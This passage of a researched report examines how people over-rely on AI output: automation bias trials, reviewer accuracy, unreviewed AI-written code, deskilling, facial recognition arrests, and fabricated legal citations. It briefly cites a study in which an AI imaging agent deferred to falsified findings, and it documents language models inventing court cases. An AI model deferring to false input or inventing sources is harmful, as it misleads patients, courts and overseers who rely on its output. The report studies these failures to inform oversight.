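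The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The agents may have missed studies or misread numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. Results also varied so much between experiments that neither average predicts what would happen at a particular bank or hospital. Still, two analyses of almost entirely different studies found the same pattern.

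In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 in addition to the usual reference works. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, these doctors had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without GPT-4, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 may have ignored good answers or asked it less useful questions than the researchers did. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they got its opinion first or second. But the doctors and the AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone.

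### How selective a reviewer has to be

Simple arithmetic explains why a reviewer so easily makes a good system worse. Let a be the share of outputs that are right, x the share of right outputs that the reviewer accepts, and y the share of wrong outputs that she overrides. If every case has only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always gives the right one, and the accuracy of the final decisions is

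a·x + (1 − a)·y

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode its advice in 30.5% of all trials, correcting an error in 9.7% and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 20.8%. Their final decisions were right 63.9% of the time, about 11 percentage points less than if they had always accepted the advice.

These people rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they had a small ability to tell the two apart. That ability would have been valuable if the AI had been wrong half the time. But this AI gave correct advice three times as often as wrong advice, so people rejected more correct advice than wrong advice.

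This condition becomes stricter as the system becomes more accurate. Suppose the bank's network is right in 99% of cases and a reviewer catches half of its errors, which would be a good result by the standards of these experiments. In 1,000 cases, she corrects five of the ten wrong outputs. If she also overrules more than five of the 990 correct ones, the bank would make fewer mistakes without her.

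This calculation counts all errors equally, but a hospital may accept ten unnecessary follow-up examinations to catch one cancer that the system missed. A radiologist who reviews the system's output can therefore be worth having even if she lowers overall accuracy. The hospital has to decide which errors matter most before it can tell whether she helps.

### Explanations

Giving reasons for a system's output may not help reviewers notice more errors, although many people expect it to. In Jabbour's trial, some clinicians saw the biased model's predictions with image-based explanations of how it had reached them, while others saw only the predictions. Accuracy was 9.1 percentage points below the level without AI for clinicians who saw explanations, and 11.3 points below it for those who did not. The difference was small enough to be chance.

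Other experiments have found some benefit, but mostly in average accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with plain AI predictions and 82.7% when the system also explained them, though twenty of them did worse with explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a study in which AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the image regions that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

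In the older of the two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference, but in the newer one, people improved more over working alone when the AI's answers came with explanations. Since the AI is usually right in such experiments, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their average performance, even if they catch fewer errors.

In a study by Orson Xu and his colleagues, published in August 2026, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to family doctors, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI system that explained its reasoning in plain language. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, the explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing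 explanation, while medical students were more easily misled. Xu suggests that experts compare the explanation with what they already know, whereas people without that knowledge treat it as part of the evidence.

However, experts can also be misled when an explanation looks like evidence. Chanda and colleagues asked their dermatologists whether the sources that CORA cited supported its answer. When a doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if at least one did. The researchers did not choose at random which answers would have convincing citations, so the errors that came with them may also have been more plausible in other ways. The numbers are also small, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

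The doctors also accepted correct advice more often when it came with convincing citations (77% of the time, compared with 34% without them). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a similar trade-off between two interfaces. Participants accepted 67.8% of the correct advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice with one interface, and accepted 77.4% and rejected 35.4% with the other. The display changed how often people followed the AI, but did not make them better at telling when they should.

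Explanations seem to help people notice errors when they make the answer easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when verifying the output is easier than solving the task alone. Someone who receives the factors of a large number can check them by multiplying. A highlighted region on a chest X-ray shows a doctor where to look, but she still has to make the same difficult judgement. Even an explanation that doesn't match what the network computed can be useful if it contains a claim she can test.

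### Other remedies

Systems can also display their confidence. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* reports that Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output, which is reasonable because a reviewer could then concentrate on the uncertain cases. But in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, displaying confidence did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. It also cannot help reviewers catch an error when the system's confidence is high.

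A better-supported measure is to have people decide before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the methods that reduce over-reliance. In Xu's study, both laypeople and doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first, and the effect was particularly strong among doctors who also saw an explanation. But the dermatologists in Chanda's study wrote down their own answers first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct ones that CORA contradicted. Deciding first also takes as long as working without AI, so an organisation that bought the system to save time has a reason not to require it.

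A person and an AI can also judge each case separately. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond AI advice* that combining independent judgements from humans and AI makes decisions more accurate than letting a person accept or reject the AI's advice. The AI's answer cannot sway a reviewer who hasn't seen it, and any disagreement flags a case that deserves a closer look.

Training people to evaluate AI output critically has less experimental support than its popularity suggests. All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had practised this, and the falsified recommendations still lowered their scores. No untrained doctors took part, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped. The training may also have been the wrong kind. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people need practice and feedback on the task itself to learn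 when to rely on the AI.

The clearest gain comes from a trial that combined a warning with a second opinion from other AI models. In the trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six written cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

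The trial cannot show which part of the package helped. It also gave the three reviewing models an easy test, because researchers had inserted the errors by hand and the models had no particular reason to share them. When a language model makes its own mistake, others trained on similar texts may well make it too. They would then give the mistake a green light, which could leave the doctor more confident in it than if she had had no second opinion.

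An AI reviewer can also defer to what it is told. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* tested whether an AI agent that had already stated a view on a medical image would change its view after receiving false findings. The result depended on the supposed source of those findings. A hospital that adds a second AI would therefore do well to have it examine the case before seeing the first one's answer, as with a human reviewer.

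### From the experiment to the office

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%. Wrong AI advice overturned a right judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate is low partly because it counts all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. By the same measure, the dermatologists in Chanda's study gave up a right answer for wrong advice in about 2% of their decisions, although they did so in about a third of the cases where CORA wrongly contradicted them. The AI in the tumour study also led the experts to correct 29 mistakes, fewer than the 38 it caused.

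That study also varied how much time the experts had. Time pressure did not make them accept wrong advice more often, but when they accepted it under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with the notes of doctors who did not. If the doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have looked different, but a program could tell the two groups apart hardly better than chance. This is some evidence against wholesale copying. It does not show how often the doctors would have caught an error, and doctors who pay little attention to a chatbot will not copy its mistakes anyway.

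The experiments also presented far more errors than most organisations would tolerate. The AI advice was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms and for half of the cases in both trials with planted ChatGPT errors. People who see an error every few minutes may become suspicious and catch more than they would in an office where only one output in a hundred is wrong. But researchers may also have chosen errors that are harder to spot than most real ones. The errors in the CORA study were more realistic, because the system made them itself and they affected only one answer in eight, but the study's questions came from collections of test questions and not from patients.

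A doctor who judges a written case under a time limit cannot order another test, ask a colleague or see how the patient looks the next day, and her mistakes put neither a patient nor her licence at risk. The International AI Safety Report notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, and Dratsch expects people to be more careful if they feel accountable for their decisions. But accountability could also have the opposite effect. A loan officer who approves a loan against the network's forecast may have to explain herself if the borrower defaults, whereas nobody is likely to question her for following the network and refusing the loan.

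A loan officer has less chance to learn from wrong advice than the participants in an experiment. Researchers can tell participants afterwards which advice was wrong, but the officer cannot find out whether an applicant she refused would have repaid the loan.

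## How linked data and growing workloads make decisions depend on AI

Loan officers decided on applications long before banks had neural networks. Organisations that hand such decisions to AI usually explain that they have too much data about each person for anyone to weigh and too many cases for staff to read. Suomi.fi's *The reasoning process of public administration cannot be unexplainable*, Finland's guidance for public authorities, warns that nobody can follow an algorithm's reasoning when it draws on massive data sets, perhaps from several sources.

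This confuses the size of the data with the method chosen to analyse it. Joining data from several sources takes an enormous number of comparisons, but computers were doing it decades before neural networks were of much use, so a large amount of data doesn't by itself require a neural network.

### Finding the same person in two registers

Suppose a tax office and a benefits office each have a register of 10 million people, with no identity number in common. Finding and joining the entries that concern the same person is called record linkage. Any entry in one register could match any entry in the other, so there are 10 million times 10 million, or 10¹⁴, possible pairs. Comparing them all would take a person about 3 million years at one pair a second, and a computer about 3 years at a million pairs a second.

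Programmers avoid most of this work by comparing only entries that agree on something, such as the date of birth, a method called blocking. The people in a register have about 30,000 different birth dates, so each date has some 333 entries in either register and about 111,000 pairs. That makes 3.3 billion pairs, which would take the computer less than an hour and the person about a century. The true number of pairs is somewhat higher because births are not spread evenly over the calendar. As Binette and Steorts (2020) point out in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, blocking on a field assumes that the field contains no errors. If a clerk mistyped somebody's birth date in one register, the program will not compare her two entries. One remedy is a second round that blocks on a different field.

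The program still has to decide which of the remaining pairs are the same person. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method in 1969. For each field, they divide how often it agrees in true matches by how often it agrees in other pairs. If the field differs, they do the same with the shares that differ. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Field | Agrees in true matches | Agrees in other pairs | Ratio if it agrees | Ratio if it differs |
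|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 0.05 |
| First name | 90% | 1% | 90 | 0.1 |
| Town | 80% | 2% | 40 | 0.2 |

Suppose one pair in 400 with equal birth dates is a true match, so the odds start at about 1 to 400. If two entries have the same surname and first name but different towns, the ratios multiply to 950 · 90 · 0.2 = 17,100. Dividing by 400 gives odds of about 43 to 1 that they are the same person, who has presumably moved.

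Fellegi and Sunter then set two thresholds. The program links the pairs above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one and leaves the rest for a clerk to review. They proved that if the ratios are right, no other rule with the same error rates leaves the clerk fewer pairs.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among pairs of different people, agreement on one field is independent of agreement on another. Twins break this assumption because they share a birth date and often a surname and a town. For twins with different first names, the calculation gives 950 · 0.1 · 40 / 400, or odds of nearly 10 to 1 that they are one person. Binette and Steorts note that the assumption often fails in practice, though the failure can do little harm when the fields distinguish people well. A clerk who looks at the twins' file can see what went wrong because the calculation has three factors and she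 knows what each means.

Linking records doesn't require a neural network. In 1959 Howard Newcombe and his colleagues used a computer to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. There were 3.9 billion possible pairs, and the computer processed ten records a minute. According to Binette and Steorts, it found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

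Some pairs of records contain too little information for any method, even a more powerful program, to determine whether they describe the same person. After the civil war in El Salvador, a United Nations commission collected testimony about the victims, often many years after their deaths. Two entries in its list have the same date and municipality and similar names, one of them badly garbled. They may describe one man twice, or a father and his son.

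### Whether the numbers call for a neural network

Joining the registers puts more facts about each person in one file. If a file contains 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the person has a job and whether they moved last year, these can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. Even if all 10 million people in the register had different combinations, they would cover less than 1% of the possibilities, so for almost any combination, an official will find no earlier case exactly like it.

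A scorecard can deal with this as well as a network can. It assigns points to each fact, adds up the points that apply and compares the total with a threshold, so 30 numbers are enough for all billion combinations. If a recent move matters only for people without a job, the designer can add points for that pair of facts, one of 435 possible pairs. The office needs a general rule because there are a billion combinations, and it needs a computer to apply the rule because there are 10 million people. Whether the rule has to be one that nobody can read depends on how much accuracy a readable one would lose.

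The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, models people can check are often as accurate as opaque ones. Her best-known example is a short set of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from a county in Florida, they did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that may draw on more than a hundred pieces of information. Rudin also objects to keeping an opaque model and adding an explanation of it. If the explanation always agreed with the model, people could use it instead, and if it sometimes disagrees, it is wrong about those cases.

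She expects equally accurate readable models to exist for other tasks too, because many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is plausible but not guaranteed, and finding the simple model can take more expert work than training a network. COMPAS is also easy to match, because it is right only about two times in three. The example shows that a long list of inputs does not necessarily improve accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about tasks on which the best models do very well.

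In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and his colleagues compared methods for tabular data, which has a row for each person and a column for each fact. They found that methods that combine many decision trees beat neural networks on typical tables of around 10,000 rows. In January 2025 Noah Hollmann and his colleagues reported that TabPFN, a network they had trained beforehand on artificial tables, did better than carefully tuned tree methods on tables of up to that size. The 2022 result was never a good argument for simple models, though it is sometimes used as one, since hardly anyone could read a combination of a thousand trees either. Sven Kruschel and his colleagues provided more relevant evidence in 2025, when they tested models that use one readable curve for each input and add up the results. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability on 20 data sets.

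That doesn't show which model would do best on the bank's own borrowers. The bank would have to try both, and the network might be slightly better. The bank would still have a choice, because it could decide how much the improvement is worth.

For images, speech and free text, there is often no alternative to a neural network. A single pixel means nothing by itself, and if a patient moves slightly, most of the numbers in a scan change even though it shows the same tumour. A scorecard with points for each pixel therefore could not work. No readable model comes close to neural networks at transcribing speech or translating a letter. Rudin's own group has built image classifiers that show which stored examples a picture resembles, but these classifiers use a neural network to judge the resemblance.

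Linked files often contain scanned payslips and doctors' letters. An office may well need a neural network to read the monthly income from a payslip, but that doesn't mean it needs one to decide the claim. An official can check the extracted figure against the payslip in a few seconds, and a scorecard can then use it.

### Six reviewers for a million files

A better argument for dependence starts from the time that staff have. Suppose the benefits office has a million linked files, of which 1% contain a wrong payment. Its system flags 90% of these and, by mistake, 5% of the others:

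Wrong payments flagged: 0.9 · 10,000 = 9,000

Correct payments flagged: 0.05 · 990,000 = 49,500

Of the 58,500 flags, 15% are right. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 9,750 hours, about what six officials can do in a year. Without the system, the office would need more than a hundred officials to read all one million files, or would have to leave most unread. Once it has organised its work around six reviewers, it can't go back to reading everything, whether the system is a network or a scorecard.

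The office also no longer sees the 941,500 files that the system does not flag, which contain the other 1,000 wrong payments. If the reviewers read 1,000 of these files at random, about a month's work for one person, they should expect to find one wrong payment. They could easily find none or three, so they would learn little about how many the system misses.

A reviewer who cleared every flag without opening the file would be right 85% of the time. Automation bias would instead push her towards confirming the flags. Either way, the low share of correct flags gives the office a strong reason to want a more accurate system. If the system wrongly flagged only 1% of the correct payments, it would raise 18,900 flags, nearly half of them right, and the review would take 3,150 hours. Almost 40,000 fewer people would come under suspicion. This is probably the strongest argument for an opaque model,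 but it holds only if the office has compared the network with a good scorecard and found that the network raises fewer false alarms.

Linkage errors also cause false alarms. At the 1959 error rate of 0.7%, a million linked files would include 7,000 that mix up two people. A claimant whose file contains a stranger's wages looks as if she is hiding income, even if every later step works correctly.

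### Linked records in government and police work

For years, governments have linked records to look for wrong payments, as the Netherlands did with SyRI and Australia with Robodebt. In March 2025, President Trump signed an order against "information silos" that directs US agencies to share and consolidate their unclassified records and to seek data from state programmes that receive federal money.

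In the same year, the Department of Homeland Security expanded SAVE, its system for checking immigration status, so that states could check many voters at once by Social Security number. Looking people up by number is about the simplest kind of linkage and needs no neural network, but it can still give a wrong answer because a Social Security record may date from before the person became a citizen. Binette and Steorts describe an equally simple rule in Georgia, which required voter registrations to match other official records exactly. Anyone could understand that rule, but a typing error or a variant spelling could still put a voter's registration on hold.

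Police in the German state of Hesse have used a more elaborate system since 2017, when the state bought the Gotham software from the American company Palantir. The system, called hessenDATA, automatically joins three police databases, and officers can add other sources, such as data from seized phones. The state argued that separate databases hide connections, as they had during the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU. At a hearing in December 2022, its interior ministry said that 2,099 people had access to the system and that it was used in around 14,000 cases a year. These figures show heavy use, but not how many of the cases the police could have handled without the system.

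In *Automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the laws behind such systems in Hesse and Hamburg. It held that automated analysis of stored data can intrude on people's rights beyond the intrusion of collecting it. How far it intrudes depends mainly on which data the police may use and which methods they may apply. Searching for statistical patterns without a concrete lead, or using a program to rate how dangerous somebody is, intrudes much more than a simple search for a known person. Both laws set too low a threshold for the police to run seriously intrusive analyses as a precaution. The Court struck down Hamburg's provision and allowed Hesse to keep using its own for a few months under strict conditions.

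The Court treated self-learning systems as a special danger. They can refine the profiles that officers use or create new ones, and may move so far from what people programmed that the state can no longer oversee them. The police may therefore use them only with special procedural safeguards. But the Court added that the officers who use a program with fixed rules, and the people it affects, can also be largely unable to scrutinize it.

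These remarks did not decide the case. The Court left open whether the existing safeguards were sufficient for self-learning systems, because the complainants had not argued this well enough. Hamburg had changed the wording of its law to make clear that the law was not meant to cover such systems, and its police had never used the power. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister announced a legal basis for a similar search system, as Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reported.

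### What people report about their own reliance

Surveys mostly measure whether organisations use AI, not whether they could still make decisions without it. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. This figure counts a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as a bank that uses a neural network to refuse loans.

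Between November 2024 and January 2025, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries how they use AI (*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025; Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Of the more than 32,000 workers in the sample, 58% said they intentionally use AI at work (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). In the Australian results, published separately, 57% said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 59% reported mistakes in their work due to AI (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025).

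The two percentages may describe different people, so they don't establish that unchecked outputs caused the mistakes. Someone can check an output and miss the error, as the dermatologists in Chanda's study did. People also differ in what they count as evaluating. One employee may think that reading a text through is enough, while another may think she also has to look up the sources. Some people may be too embarrassed to admit that they relied on unchecked outputs. Relying on an unchecked output is also sometimes sensible, for instance when it is a list of possible titles for a talk. The answers show that unchecked use is common, but not how many important decisions rest on it.

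### When there is more to review than people can read

Software companies keep records that avoid some of these problems. When a developer wants to change a program, she normally submits the change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it takes effect. The company's system records who reviewed what.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months submitted an average of 44.3 changes a month each, up from 21.2. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19%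 to about 84%.

Staff reviewed more changes than before, but the number of changes grew faster. For every 100 changes in early 2025 there were 310 a year later. Of these, the number that a person reviewed rose from about 89 to about 211, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99. The share of changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment.

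The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They caution that these measures miss many defects, including code that works but is hard to maintain. The cause of the growth is less certain than the growth itself, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they could link AI to an increase of about 1.5 times, rather than 2.09. The company had many new projects and set no limit on spending for AI tools, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound for other firms.

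Studies of other developers have broadly similar findings. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a 2026 survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% reported more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, describes fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. At one company it covers, StrongDM, the lack of human review is a policy rather than a result of overwork. The company's instructions to its AI agents include "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

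*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests caution about blaming the AI for such figures. In public AI projects, people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active people. The review rate was lowest, below 30%, for the contributors the study calls fleet operators. But much of the difference existed before such tools were in use, since the rate for these contributors was only about 50% in early 2024, compared with around 80% for changes in general.

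### Whether people lose the skill to decide alone

A company that needs more human review can hire reviewers only if people still know how to do the work. Schliesser worries that as organisations redesign their procedures around language models and drop steps that people could follow, the skills for dealing with failures may become scarce. This is a prediction, and the best evidence for it so far comes from medicine.

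In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Some clinics use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced doctors in the study found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

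The doctors may have become less attentive without the marks they were now used to. But the mix of patients examined without AI may also have changed. Once the system was available, only some examinations were done without it, and patients were not assigned to these at random. If doctors tended to use the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the rest would fall even if the doctors were as good as before. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and still found a decline, but they could adjust only for differences in the records.

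In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI system. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
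| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group's performance differed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so a loss of skill may be real but temporary.

The two studies may not disagree. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. They would also have learned a good deal over nearly two years with or without AI, which could have hidden a loss. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of practice and AI, however many examinations it includes.

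The Norwegian design still comes closest to measuring dependence, because the researchers took the system away and watched what people did. A bank could run a more rigorous test by switching off its network for a randomly chosen tenth of applications, letting loan officers decide those alone, and comparing their decision times and the share of loans that went bad with the rest. The result would hold only for the officers the bank has at the time. If it runs the test after ten years with the network, most of its officers may never have decided on a loan without it.

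## Cases in which people acted on computer results they had not checked

Experiments and office records show how often people miss errors, but seldom what happens to the person affected by the decision. Courts, inquiries and auditors can supply some of that information, because they reconstruct what a system computed, who relied on it and what those people could have checked.

### Arrests after a facial recognition match

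A facial recognition program uses a neural network to turn a photograph into a list of numbers. It compares this list with the lists for stored photographs and returns the closest ones. Some photograph is always closest, even if the collection contains no picture of the person the police want. Suppose the program confuses two strangers only once in a million comparisons. A search through 10 million photographs would still return photographs of about ten innocent people.

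In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. A face-recognition search using a blurred image from the shop's camera had listed an old driving-licence photo of Williams as the ninth candidate. A detective then showed a set of photos that included Williams to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had watched the video but had not seen the theft itself. The police could have asked Williams where he was at the time of the theft before they arrested him. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, an account by the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that represented him, Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate who issued the warrant by leaving facts out of the application.

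Detroit settled in June 2024 and agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The settlement bars police from arresting anyone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. Police also need independent evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they can hold a line-up (ACLU, *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*).

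The rule about line-ups matters because the face recognition program selects people who look like the culprit. A witness who sees one of them among several strangers is likely to choose that person, guilty or not, so her choice is much weaker evidence than it seems. Biometric Update reported that two witnesses picked Robert Dillon from a group of similar photographs. Its article *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* lists him as the fifteenth person whom US police wrongly arrested after a false match.

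The settlement also gave the police 180 days to audit every case since 2017 in which they had used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. The ACLU (2024) notes that they must tell the prosecutor about any case in which a match, with or without a line-up, was the only evidence. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Facial recognition searches in Detroit have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). That figure comes from a machine-written summary of a news article, and it can't show whether officers gave up careless searches or useful ones.

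Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used false identity cards to steal from banks in the spring of 2025. A search with the program Clearview AI linked the photo on one of the cards to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. US marshals arrested her in July, and she spent more than five months in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December, after her bank records had shown that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. The match may still have been correct, because the photo on the card may have been of Lipps.

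Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026) reports that Fargo's police chief at the time later admitted that his officers had believed the program had analysed the banks' security footage, when it had analysed only the card. He also pointed out that a person whose photo is on a false card did not necessarily use it. A thief can copy a stranger's picture from the internet, and even a perfectly accurate program would then lead the police to the stranger.

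Lipps is now suing the city and a detective. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* summarises her complaint, in which she says that she has a neck tattoo and the woman in the footage did not. She also says that police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. If that is right, West Fargo police treated the network's output as a lead to be checked.

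In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar lawsuit go ahead. Prosecutors had dropped a cheque fraud charge against Alain Vizcay Osorio after he showed he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. He also refused, for now, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which often protects American officials from damages. The court has not yet decided whether Osorio's claims about the detective are true.

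By August 2025, Biometric Update had reported ten known false arrests after facial recognition matches in the United States, nine of them of Black people. In September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre on policing, put the number at 16 or more. The true number is probably higher. AI Incident Database's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Software Causes Wrongful Arrests Without Defendant Knowledge* notes that some defendants never learn that the police used the technology, and an ACLU lawyer has said that officers sometimes deliberately leave it out of their notes.

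### Citations to cases that do not exist

A language model writes legal citations one token at a time, as it writes everything else, so it can give a plausible name, court and date for a judgment that no court delivered. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers $5,000 for a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since kept a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI.

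The database contained 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries and found that people without a lawyer were responsible for 885 and that 587 involved lawyers. Of the 587 cases involving lawyers, 116 led to a professional sanction from a court or professional body. The database records a sum of money in 158 of the 587, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.

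A client can lose a case because their lawyer did not check citations. In a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He said he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself. He then filed two more documents with invented cases while the court was dealing with the first. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,878 towards the other side's costs.

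In most of these cases, a judge or an opponent caught the invented material before anyone based a decision on it. Charlotin's database also includes more troubling cases, in which the decision-maker relied on it. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award cited authorities that did not exist. In May the Supreme Court of Georgia set aside a trial court's order after both the prosecutor and the judge had relied on invented citations, and it barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

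Looking up the citations would have prevented all of this, without anyone having to look inside a language model. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that finds the cited case, if it exists. Korea JoongAng Daily's *No precedent for this* reports that judges in South Korea look up the case number when a brief seems odd. One of them complained that judges used to be able to trust what a brief said and may now have to check every citation, so part of the work that the lawyers saved has moved to the courts.

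Checking that a cited case exists catches only the simplest mistakes. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis that classed 53% of 3,609 errors as invented cases, 26% as false descriptions of real cases and 20% as false quotations. Somebody has to read the case to find a false description, even when a research tool retrieves real documents before it answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and his colleagues in which such tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time.

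Official reports have the same problem, but no opponent is paid to look for errors in them. Paoli (2025) writes in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that the consultancy's report for a Canadian province on its shortage of nurses and doctors cited nonexistent studies under the names of real researchers. South Africa withdrew a draft national policy on AI after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic references were invented. George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, also mentions a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency in which 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong.

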